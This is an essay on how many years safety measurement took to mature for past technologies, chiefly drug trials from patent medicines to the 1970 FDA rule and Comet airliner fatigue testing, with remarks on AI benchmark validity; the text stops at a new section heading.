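# How long measurement took to mature for past technologies, and what that suggests for AI evaluation

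## What mature measurement means and how the lag is counted

People often use a new technology for years before anyone can say reliably how safe it is. Medicines, aircraft, software and networked computers were all in wide use while doctors, engineers and officials were still working out how to measure their dangers. Artificial intelligence is now in the same position. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) says the safety of these systems in real use is very often poorly understood, and looks to transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals for lessons.

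The lag is the number of years from a technology's first wide use to the first measurement of its safety or performance that a regulator could soundly rely on. If past lags were about five years, tests of AI systems might be close to maturity, but if they were about fifty, governments will be making decisions about AI for a long time without measurements of that quality. A handful of past cases can supply a base rate as a starting point for a forecast, though a shaky one. The length of each lag depends heavily on what "soundly rely on" means, so that has to be defined before the lags are counted.

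### The vocabulary of measurement

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a group of international bodies that maintains the field's standard vocabulary, defines metrology as the "science of measurement and its application" (JCGM, 2012). Metrology is why a litre of petrol is the same amount at different filling stations.

Every measurement carries uncertainty, the spread of values that the evidence leaves reasonable. If a kitchen scale reads 500 grams, the cook may only be able to conclude that the weight is between 495 and 505 grams. Better instruments narrow the spread, but they can't remove what JCGM calls definitional uncertainty, which comes from limited detail in the definition of what is being measured. A steel rod, for example, has no exact length until someone states the temperature. "The safety of a car" is far vaguer than the length of a rod, and its meaning has changed.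 As Weidinger and colleagues recount, the car industry first attributed accidents to drivers and responded with driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. When accidents kept rising, attention turned to how well the car protects people in a crash, and European rules later extended this to pedestrians and cyclists.

Reproducibility is agreement between results when the place, the people and the equipment all change. Two clinics with different nurses and cuffs should find about the same blood pressure in the same patient. Researchers can quantify this agreement. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models. A second reviewer answered the same questions about 46 of them, and agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

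*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes validity as how well a tool "actually measures what it claims to measure". A bathroom scale is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of fitness, however precise its readings. Predictive validity, or how well a result predicts what happens outside the test, matters most to a regulator. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators and so uses numbers people can handle by hand. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Of the 445 benchmarks, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity, and only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results.

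A surrogate measure is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome people care about, as when a smoke alarm detects smoke to warn of fire. Much of safety measurement relies on surrogates because the real outcome is slow, rare or dreadful, but even a sensible-looking surrogate can mislead. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US medicines regulator and the National Institutes of Health, describes an example from cardiology. After a heart attack, patients who have more than ten premature beats an hour have a much higher risk of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials tested three drugs that suppress those beats. The drugs made the beats much rarer but markedly increased the number of deaths.

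Patients with more premature beats were more likely to die, but nobody had shown that reducing the beats would prevent deaths. A drug can also have effects other than the one being measured. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group therefore asks for more than correlation. A validated surrogate needs a clear mechanism and, in most cases, several randomised trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on patients. Blood pressure has met that standard for strokes and heart attacks, and LDL cholesterol has met it for cardiovascular disease.

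### Five milestones

These ideas turn into five steps, each of which a historian can try to date:

1. Wide use: the technology is on general sale, or the public meets it in large numbers.
2. First agreed measure: specialists settle on a quantity to report, even if they still obtain it in different ways.
3. Reproducible standard method: a written procedure gives different assessors about the same result.
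4. Binding use by a regulator: an authority permits or forbids on the strength of that result.
5. Proof that the measure predicts outcomes: trials or field records tie the result to the harm or benefit it stands for.

A measurement is regulatory-grade only when it has met the last three. It can meet them in any order, and the law often changes before the proof exists.

European limits on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars give good reason to doubt that binding use is a sufficient test of maturity, even though a regulator presumably examined the measure before adopting it. Manufacturers had to meet the limit to get a model approved. The limit fell by a factor of five between the Euro 1 and Euro 5 standards, but the OECD's *Real-world vehicle emissions* reports that emissions on the road stayed more or less constant. An official who saw only the approval figures would have wrongly concluded that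 road emissions had also fallen fivefold.

ICCT, a clean-transport research group, compiled road tests of later models, most of them done with portable instruments on board. Euro 5 diesels averaged 4.1 times their limit of 180 milligrams per kilometre, and Euro 6 diesels averaged 4.5 times their limit of 80. Only one in ten of the Euro 6 cars would have met the limit on the road. The averages work out to about 740 and 360 milligrams, so the last tightening of the limit coincided with cleaner cars. By then the limit had some connection with emissions on the road, but it still couldn't be used to predict how much a given car emitted, because some models came in under the limit and others exceeded it twelvefold.

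A regulator can have good reasons to act before a measure is proven. Under accelerated approval, the FDA may approve a drug for a serious, life-threatening disease based on a surrogate endpoint that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, with confirmatory trials to follow once the drug is on sale. That may well be the right decision for patients who have no other treatment, but the surrogate is still unproven, so the lag continues until the later trials show whether it predicts benefit.

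Legislators can also demand a measurement that does not exist yet. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires evidence of comprehensive risk assessment for general-purpose AI models. An analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Models can also be tested in other ways, so the true gap is probably narrower than this suggests. But requiring a risk assessment does not create a method for measuring the risk, and only such a method can meet the third and fifth milestones.

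### Where the clock starts and stops

The measured lag can differ several-fold depending on which dates are used. In a hypothetical case, an inventor patents a device in 1900 and shops sell it widely from 1910. Engineers agree on a measure of its safety in 1925, laboratories settle on a standard method in 1935, a law adopts a limit in 1940, and a study shows in 1960 that the measure predicts injuries. The lag is 15 years from wide sale to the first agreed measure, 30 from wide sale to the law, 50 from wide sale to the study, and 60 from the patent to the study. All four figures are accurate, so a writer could make measurement seem to catch up quickly or slowly by choosing which one to report.

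Three estimates of the delay between medical research and clinical practice all came out at 17 years, but each covered a different stretch of the process, so they don't corroborate one another.

The lag runs from first wide sale or public use to the last of the five milestones. It starts when the public begins to bear the risk, since an invention in a workshop endangers few people besides the inventor. It runs to the last milestone because, in cases like the diesel limit, stopping at the law would have counted a number as mature while it was still misleading the people who used it. Later refinements do not extend the lag, because a rule that waited for a final version might never give an end date. Car safety tests, for example, kept changing after they became useful.

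This strict rule produces longer lags than most alternatives would. A reader who considers a reproducible test with legal force sufficient can stop counting at the fourth milestone whenever the proof came later, and will often get a much shorter lag. Each history below ends with a date for every milestone so that readers can recalculate the lag. The start date also depends on a judgement about what counts as "wide use", which can easily shift it by several years. Where the last milestone has not been reached, the history gives only a minimum lag, which statisticians call a censored case.

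### Why rare failures are the hardest to measure

The fifth milestone is usually the slow one, and part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a product fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance that a single trial passes is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants enough trials that a clean record would be unlikely if the product were as bad as *p*. With the usual 95% standard, "unlikely" means a chance of at most 5%:

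(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 1%, this gives 2.9957 / 0.01005, or 298.07, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and the formula simplifies to *n* ≈ 3/*p*, known as the zero-failure rule. By this rule, 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is less than 1%, but no stronger claim.

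| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all passed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 5.7 years |

The table assumes a perfect record. A plan that tolerates a single failure needs 473 trials for the 1% claim instead of 299.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the same rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 patients and no deaths has shown, at this level of confidence, only that the risk of death is no more than about 3%, which would be alarming for many operations. Eypasch and colleagues took the rule from the statistician Hanley, who had published it in 1983 under the title "If nothing goes wrong is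 everything alright?"

One objection to the rule is that it ignores what the tester knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues for combining the clean record with earlier knowledge, and warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when used in later decisions. The objection is fair where earlier knowledge exists, as with the tenth version of a familiar pump. Combining the two helps less with a new kind of technology, where people disagree about what to assume. Trying to be neutral doesn't settle the disagreement, because Bayesian statistics has more than one standard way to express ignorance. Supporting the same 1% claim takes 298 clean trials with the uniform prior and about 190 with the Jeffreys prior.

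Computers can run thousands of trials side by side, so software and AI tests can often reach the required number. The formula's assumptions are harder to meet. The trials must be independent and resemble real use; 299 near-copies of one easy question are closer to a single trial. The standard way to meet these two conditions is to draw tasks at random from a defined range, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of AI benchmarks used any random sampling. The product must also stay the same. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) points out that the classical idea of reliability assumes an unchanging object, whereas AI systems change with new data and further training. A failure-free record for last month's version is therefore evidence about this month's only to the extent that the two are alike.

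The natural way around this problem is to measure a surrogate, such as a premature heartbeat or a near miss, which testers can observe far more often than a death. But someone must then prove that the surrogate predicts the rare event, and direct proof requires enough rare events for comparison. For the rarest harms, those events may appear only once the public is using the product. To rule out a side effect that strikes one person in 20,000, a trial would need about 60,000 people from the group at risk, all unharmed. Weidinger and colleagues credit an American database of reported side effects with helping to reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after the COVID-19 vaccines were in general use. The finding led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosing for males aged 12 to 17.

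## Medicines: from labelling laws to the controlled trial

Around 1900, no federal regulations protected the public in the United States from dangerous drugs, as Meadows recounts in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (2006). Much of the trade was in patent medicines, branded remedies for which the law protected only the label and the bottle. According to the historian Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, they made up 28% of the drugs on the market in 1880 and 72% of drug sales by 1900. Makers advertised products with no active ingredient at least as heavily as those that had one.

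In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a council that checked what drugs contained and awarded a seal to those it accepted. The council wanted clinical studies but had no money to support them and no authority to require them, so it relied on the opinions of respected specialists.

### Labels and poisons, 1906 to 1938

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was mostly about labels. Makers had to declare any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol, and the Act banned "false and misleading" statements. In a 1911 case about a product called Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban covered claims about a drug's ingredients and identity, but not its effects. Congress then banned false claims of a cure, but only where the seller intended to defraud, so officials had to prove what the seller believed.

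Banbar, made from milk sugar and the plant horsetail, was sold as a cure for diabetes. Some diabetics took it instead of insulin, which would have kept them alive. When the FDA seized it in the mid-1930s, the maker produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that those customers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale until the law changed in 1938. The certificates showed that the letters were worthless as evidence, but measuring Banbar's effect would have required comparing its users with similar patients who took something else.

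The law changed because of a poisoning in 1937. Sulfanilamide, the first sulfa drug, worked well against streptococcal infections as a tablet or powder. That year the S.E. Massengill Company dissolved it in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze, to make a raspberry-flavoured liquid. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that the company checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance. A few simple animal tests would have shown that it was deadly, but no law required them. The liquid killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (2013). The FDA and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They could legally seize it because it was sold as an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. The FDA would have had no power to seize it if the company had called it a "solution".

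The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to give the FDA safety data before they sold a new drug. They had to test it by "all methods reasonably applicable", but the Act did not name any methods. A company could start selling if it heard nothing within 60 days. Companies did not have to show that a drug worked, although officials blocked many worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes by classing them as unsafe. FDA scientists published an outline of good trial methods shortly before the Second World War, with a disclaimer that it was not a regulation. Junod concludes that disasters expanded the agency's legal authority faster than the science of testing advanced.

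### How the streptomycin trial worked

Animal tests can detect a poison like diethylene glycol. It is much harder to show that a drug cures people, because many patients get better without it. Tuberculosis of the lungs was a notorious example. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) describes a trial of sanocrysin, a gold compound that was in fashion from the mid-1920s to the mid-1930s. In 1931, researchers in Detroit tested it on 24 patients in two matched groups. They flipped a coin to choose which group would get the gold. The other group got injections of distilled water and did better.

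Researchers had been comparing groups of patients for decades, usually by alternation, in which every second patient gets the new treatment. In 1898 the Danish physician Johannes Fibiger published a trial in which only patients admitted on alternate days received a diphtheria serum. With alternation, however, the doctor knows which treatment the next patient will receive. Matthews (2026) describes a British pneumonia trial of the early 1930s in which doctors put older patients in the comparison group so as not to waste serum on them. This would have made the serum look more effective than it was, since older patients are more likely to die of pneumonia. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill noticed the problem when he reviewed the trial in 1933.

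Hill got the chance to fix it after the war. In 1943, researchers in New Jersey had isolated streptomycin, an antibiotic that killed tuberculosis bacteria. Britain could afford only 50 kilograms, which cost $320,000. The Medical Research Council (MRC), the state body that funded British medical research, used most of it to test whether the drug worked against tuberculosis of the lungs.

A panel first selected patients aged 15 to 30 with a severe, recent and worsening infection in both lungs that surgeons could not treat by collapsing a lung. Choosing similar patients kept differences in age or stage of disease from hiding the drug's effect.

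Hill used random numbers to draw up a separate sequence of allocations for each sex at each hospital, and his team sealed them in numbered envelopes. Once the panel accepted a patient, the central office opened the next envelope and found a card marked S for streptomycin or C for control. Nobody could steer a favoured patient towards the drug or a hopeless case away from it, because the card stayed hidden until the patient was accepted.

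Both groups received bed rest, the standard treatment of the time, and one group also received streptomycin. The controls got no dummy injections, and none of the patients knew they were in a trial. Crofton, who ran the trial at one of the hospitals, recalls in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004) that patients allocated to bed rest alone got priority for scarce hospital beds.

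Doctors on the wards could tell who was on the drug, and hope might have biased their judgement of who was improving. Three specialists therefore graded the monthly chest X-rays without knowing which group each patient was in, a precaution called blinding. The bacteriologists who tested the patients' sputum were also blinded, but counting deaths did not require blinding.

After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, against 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. The death rates were 7.3% and 26.9%, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. Luck alone could produce some difference, so the next step is to work out how much. If the drug did nothing, both groups would share one underlying death rate, and the best estimate of it would be 18 deaths among 107 patients, or 16.8%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that chance would then produce, is

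√[0.168 × 0.832 × (1/55 + 1/52)] = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points.

The observed difference is 2.72 times as large as that, the same figure that Armitage (2009) gives in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*. A useless drug would produce a gap this wide, in one direction or the other, about seven times in a thousand. (Crofton gives 15 deaths among the controls instead of 14, but that would make the ratio 2.92.)

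The trial was much better at showing that streptomycin saved lives than at showing how many. A 95% range for the difference in death rates runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points, and Armitage calls the ratio of the two rates "very imprecise". The advantage also shrank with time. By Crofton's count, 8 of the 51 surviving streptomycin patients died in the next six months, against 9 of the 37 surviving controls. The bacteria in many patients had become resistant to the drug, and the MRC cut the treatment from six months to four. Researchers soon found that giving a second drug with streptomycin reduced resistance.

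It was also a weak test of safety. Many patients had side effects, including inner-ear damage that caused giddiness, but none so severe that the doctors stopped the treatment. By the zero-failure rule, seeing no effects that severe in 55 patients only rules out a rate above about 5%.

The new method spread slowly. The MRC went back to alternation for some later streptomycin trials, and Matthews found that Hill's widely read textbook kept recommending alternation until its 1955 edition. Doctors did not always act on trial results either. Valier and Timmermann (2008), in *Clinical Trials and the Reorganization of Medical Research in post-Second World War Britain*, describe how British physicians gave up sanatoriums and bed rest for tuberculosis only after years of further trials.

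### From "substantial evidence" to a working definition

No American law yet required a trial like this. The push for one came from a Senate investigation of drug prices, led by Estes Kefauver, which began hearing witnesses on drug testing in 1960. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware later reviewed the testimony in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). One professor of pharmacology complained that even the best companies were sending the FDA a "welter of anecdotal case reports and uncontrolled clinical studies". Another witness pointed out that doctors had believed in leeches for centuries based on their impressions. The president of Eli Lilly, speaking for the drug makers, agreed that companies should have to show that a new drug works.

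While the bill was before Congress, news spread that thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany and Britain, had caused severe birth defects. It was not sold in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it. Next Big Idea Club's *Drugs and the FDA* recounts that when Kelsey asked the company for proper long-term safety studies, it sent testimonials, much as the maker of Banbar had done.

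In 1962 Congress amended the Act to require companies to get the FDA's positive approval before selling a new drug, and to support their claims with "substantial evidence" that the drug was effective. The amendment defined this evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label.

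The 1962 law did not explain what made an investigation well controlled. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, told the agency's magazine (Bren) that most people did not know how to run controlled trials in 1962 and that the early ones were full of problems. The FDA first set out its criteria in a regulation in September 1969. The Delaware court threw the regulation out because the agency had not let anyone comment on it beforehand, so the FDA consulted the industry and issued a new version in May 1970.

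The drug makers' association sued again. It had accepted the criteria as scientifically sound for entirely new drugs, but it wanted a lower standard for drugs already on sale. It argued that Congress had meant to allow any drug that a substantial number of experts believed to be effective, even if most experts disagreed. The court rejected this reading, so expert belief could no longer replace evidence, though experts still had to interpret that evidence.

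The current version of the rule, FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, describes the purpose of a trial as separating the drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". The streptomycin trial had addressed the first with a control group and the last with blinded X-ray readers. As Junod notes, the 1970 regulation also accepted comparisons with historical data, so randomisation was not always compulsory.

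Later rules closed gaps in the 1970 regulation. The most important is probably E9, a statistical guideline that regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed in 1998 through the International Conference on Harmonisation. Under E9, researchers should choose the main outcome and the analysis before they see the results. Otherwise they could measure ten unrelated outcomes and report whichever looked best. Even with a useless drug, the chance that at least one of the ten would pass the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers should also analyse patients in the group they were allocated to, including those who stopped taking the drug. If they dropped everyone who felt too ill to continue, a harmful drug could look good.

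### What had been sold without proof

The 1962 amendments applied to old drugs as well as new ones, so the FDA had to review every drug it had approved on safety alone since 1938. The review produced an unusually direct record of what companies sell when nobody requires a valid measurement of benefit.

In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to do the work, which became known as the Drug Efficacy Study. Thirty panels of six experts spent about two years reviewing some 4,000 formulations from 237 firms. The FDA's narrower count is about 3,400 products, with more than 16,000 claimed uses. The panels rated about 7% of the drugs ineffective, either outright or as fixed combinations of ingredients, and a considerable number effective. Most of the rest received intermediate ratings such as "probably effective" or "possibly effective", or worked for only some of their claimed uses.

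The middle group matters more than the 7%, because "possibly effective" meant that a panel of specialists had looked at everything the manufacturer sent and still couldn't tell whether the drug worked. According to the summary in FDA rules, the Academy's final report described the quality of the evidence as poor. The review applied to more than 80% of the drugs then on the market.

The FDA then asked companies to support their claims with data. Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, reprints the agency's answers to questions from Congress about the outcome. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the 3,400 products effective for at least one use, which left roughly 1,175, or 35%, with no proven use. Some of those were still awaiting a decision, and others may have worked even though no one had paid for a trial, so we can't conclude that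 a third of the drugs were useless. However, a product counted as effective if only one of its claims was proven, and the average product had almost five.

These figures understate the problem, because the FDA estimated that each reviewed product had five close copies on the market. Cleaning up the market took far longer than the review. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision on a group of hormone tablets in May 2026, sixty years after the study began, and lists five proceedings that are still open. Companies may keep selling the drugs involved until those proceedings end.

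Expert panels could also be too generous. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes a panel that reviewed fourteen studies of the oral decongestant phenylephrine. Only a few had found any benefit, and the manufacturer had funded most of the fourteen. The panel judged the drug safe and effective anyway, and it stayed in cold medicines for about fifty more years. The FDA announced plans to withdraw it in November 2024.

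### A surrogate fails inside a mature system

By the late 1980s the American system had the legal power, a written standard and nearly two decades of practice with it, but it could still measure the wrong outcome. The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the case of the premature heartbeats described earlier. The FDA had approved two of the trial's drugs, flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986, for disorders of heart rhythm. Many cardiologists expected suppressing premature beats after a heart attack to prevent sudden deaths as well.

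The trial's design favoured that idea, because the drugs had already worked, by the surrogate measure, in every patient in the main comparison. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or switch to a placebo, a dummy pill.

The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, in 1989. In the full results, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). By the same calculation as for streptomycin, the difference is about four standard errors, which chance alone would very rarely produce. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest,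 against 3 of the 660 not taking it.

No doctor could have noticed this from ordinary practice. People who have had a heart attack often die within a year, so a cardiologist who lost 8% of these patients would not have found it unusual, and each patient's heart trace would have looked better on the drug. Only a comparison with a control group showed that more than half of the deaths would probably not have happened on placebo.

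The failure is therefore evidence against the surrogate more than against the controlled trial, which is how researchers caught it. But it also means that a regulator with a sound method still has to validate each new surrogate separately. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who studies the FDA, is open to wider use of surrogates where they speed up access to drugs, but he said on Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that regulators who rely on them also need some degree of follow-up.

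### Did the regulator create the method?

Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, write that modern drugs "co-evolved with systematic testing regimes". On their account, the core of the system is that the state requires a minimum set of experiments and can veto a product based on the results. A company can't earn anything from a new drug until the drug has passed, so it pays for trials it would otherwise skip. Carpenter argued on the podcast that without the FDA's veto there would be fewer randomised trials and weaker evidence.

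The drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 are good evidence that publishing a method was not enough to make companies use it. The FDA could already block a drug as unsafe in those years, and from 1948 anyone could read in the *British Medical Journal* how to run a randomised trial. Yet when the Academy's panels asked manufacturers for proof that their products worked, most of what they received was poor.

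The account is weaker at explaining where the method came from. No British regulator in 1946 could refuse a drug for lack of proof that it worked. Hill wanted to stop doctors from biasing the comparison, and the shortage of streptomycin helped him introduce the method. Yoshioka argues that the MRC was under intense public pressure to share out the drug fairly, and that sealed envelopes relieved its doctors of choosing who would get it. The British state contributed by buying the drug and funding the research. It seems fair to credit researchers with inventing the controlled trial before any regulator asked for it, and regulators with making it routine.

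Arguably, science had little to do with the timing of these laws. A drug bill was stalled in Congress in 1937 until the sulfanilamide deaths revived it, and Ballentine writes that history repeated itself in 1962. The remedy did not always closely match the disaster. Thalidomide was a safety failure, and according to FDA training slides it is "not obvious" why it led to a rule about effectiveness.

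This is right about the dates of the laws. If the thalidomide scandal had broken five years later, the binding rule might well have come five years later too. The sulfanilamide case is even stronger evidence against the view that regulation waits for measurement, because the animal tests that would have exposed the poison already existed, but no law required manufacturers to use them.

Politics decided when officials got the power to demand proof, but even after a disaster, lawmakers could require only what somebody already knew how to do. In 1938 Congress asked for "all methods reasonably applicable" without specifying them. In 1962 it could ask for well-controlled investigations because witnesses had spent two years explaining to senators what those were. The FDA then took another seven years to write down what the phrase required.

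### Dating the milestones

For medicines, the measurement that matured is that of the difference in outcome between treated patients and a fair comparison group. Laboratories learned much sooner to standardise the strength of some drugs, such as insulin, but a drug's strength does not show whether it helps patients. The starting date depends on what counts as the technology. The table uses 1900 for patent medicines, which dominated drug sales then, and 1936 for the sulfa drugs, which brought powerful modern medicines into ordinary American practice.

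| Milestone | Date | Years after 1900 | Years after 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreed measure: Hill's articles and textbook teach doctors to compare treated and control groups | 1937 | 37 | 1 |
| Reproducible standard method: the MRC publishes the streptomycin trial | 1948 | 48 | 12 |
| Proof that the measure predicts outcomes: tuberculosis results in Edinburgh | 1964 | 64 | 28 |
| Binding use by a regulator: the FDA defines a well-controlled trial | 1970 | 70 | 34 |

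The lag is therefore about 70 years counting from patent medicines, or about 34 counting from the sulfa drugs. The longer figure better fits the rule of counting from when the public begins to bear the risk, and starting in 1880 would add 20 years to it. The shorter figure is a fairer guide to how long it took to measure drugs that had strong effects.

The 1964 date is the most debatable. A trial that counts deaths measures what people care about, so the remaining doubt is whether ordinary patients will fare as the trial patients did. Crofton reports that a team in Edinburgh reached a 100% cure rate for tuberculosis of the lungs, using treatments worked out largely through randomised trials. Not long before, the disease had killed half of those who caught it. Careful tracking of drug resistance and well-organised clinics also contributed, and this is only one disease. Dating binding use from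 the 1962 amendments would end the count at 1964 and give 64 and 28 years. E9 does not extend the lag, because it refined a method that regulators were already using.

All these figures are for trials that measure a benefit to patients directly. Surrogate measures have separate timelines, and the one for premature heartbeats ended when CAST refuted their use as a surrogate.

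## Aircraft: from the first airlines to a numerical limit on failure

Researchers could measure streptomycin's effect with 107 patients because 18 of them died within six months. Airliners crash too rarely for a comparison like that, so aviation authorities came to rely on inspections, strength tests, the study of wreckage and, since the 1960s, calculation. The best-known result of the calculations is a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which no manufacturer could demonstrate with test flights before a new aircraft is approved.

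A Florida airline sold seats on scheduled flights in January 1914 but closed within months. Lasting services began in Europe in 1919. In the United States, President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, issue airworthiness certificates and investigate accidents, according to *The First Federal Aviation Inspector*, a history from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's regulator. The major American drug laws followed poisonings and scandals, but aircraft makers asked for this law. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*, industry leaders thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential until the government raised safety standards.

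The first regulations appeared that December. They ran to 45 pages, according to General Aviation News (2011), and covered pilots, mechanics, markings and traffic rules as well as aircraft. Their most durable idea was the type certificate, which approves a design so that a company can build many copies of it. The Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane, received the first one on 29 March 1927, two months after its maker applied (*The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*). Officials had issued 287 by January 1930 (FAA, *William P MacCracken Jr*). A certificate meant that the government accepted the design, but it did not include an estimate of how often such aircraft would crash.

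### The Comet's two fatigue tests

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. Its cabin had to withstand a pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch between the inside and outside air, about 50% more than usual. Each flight pressurized the cabin and then released the pressure. Metal that easily withstands a load once can crack after thousands of repetitions, a process called fatigue.

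The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how de Havilland tested for this. British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure. The company and the Air Registration Board, which set the British requirements, both believed that a cabin that survived this undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, so a single high-pressure test took the place of thousands at lower pressure.

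Engineers began to doubt the surrogate in mid-1952, when Comets were already flying. The Board proposed a repeated-pressure test in June 1953, and de Havilland ran one on the front section it had used for its strength tests. The section had already survived about 2,000 pressurisations, and it took another 16,000 before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. De Havilland wanted a life of 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800, so the margin looked ample.

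On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, and all 35 people on board died. Engineers then modified the fleet to guard against every cause they could imagine. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* notes that these included wing fatigue but not cabin fatigue. Comets went back into service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples after 900 flights, and 21 people died.

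The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a government research centre, then tested a complete Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. Its engineers put the cabin in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of each flight. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts. Water barely compresses, so a burst would be mild and would leave its starting point intact. With air, the cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. The cabin burst after 1,830 simulated flights, which brought its total to 3,060, and the failure began at the corner of a window.

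De Havilland had found the right weak spot in 1953, but its test gave a life about six times as long. The stress at the window corners explains the difference. The company had calculated an average of about 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches of skin. Measurements at Farnborough put the stress at the edge at about 43,000, or two-thirds of what the metal could bear.

De Havilland objected that this could not be right, because doubling the pressure would have doubled the stress to 86,000, well above the metal's breaking strength of 65,000, and yet its test section had survived double pressure. But metal can stretch slightly at a corner, which relieves the stress there. The FAA explains that the stretching also made the metal more resistant to fatigue. De Havilland then ran its fatigue test on the same section, so it overestimated the life of the cabins passengers flew in,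 which had never undergone the double-pressure test.

Unlike a real cabin, the test section also had a stiff bulkhead near the windows, and nobody could say whether this made the section stronger or weaker.

A single specimen would have been weak evidence even without these faults. Cabins built to the same drawings last for different lengths of time, and experience suggested that the longest-lived would last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. The tank cabin and the two that crashed fit within that range, since the longest life among them, 3,060 pressurisations, was only 3.4 times the shortest, 900. De Havilland's 18,000 pressurisations were 20 times the shortest, a gap that ordinary variation probably would not have explained. At the inquiry a lawyer asked P. B. Walker, Farnborough's head of structures, what safe life the tank result implied. "I shouldn't have thought it was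 worth flying at all," he replied, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Comet Inquiry* (1954). If the tank cabin was one of the strongest, the weakest could have burst after about 340 flights.

The Board's chief technical officer, Walter Tye, was not fully convinced. He thought the tank test showed that fatigue was possible but not probable, because two cabins had failed at around a third of the tank cabin's life. The court also relied on other evidence. An Italian fishing boat had brought up a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof with signs of fatigue beside an aerial window, and investigators had ruled out the other causes they examined.

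The court did not blame de Havilland, which had followed good practice and exceeded the rules. Everyone, including the regulator, had misjudged what a strength test proved. A British rule of July 1956 required a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

### Collisions, recorders and cracks

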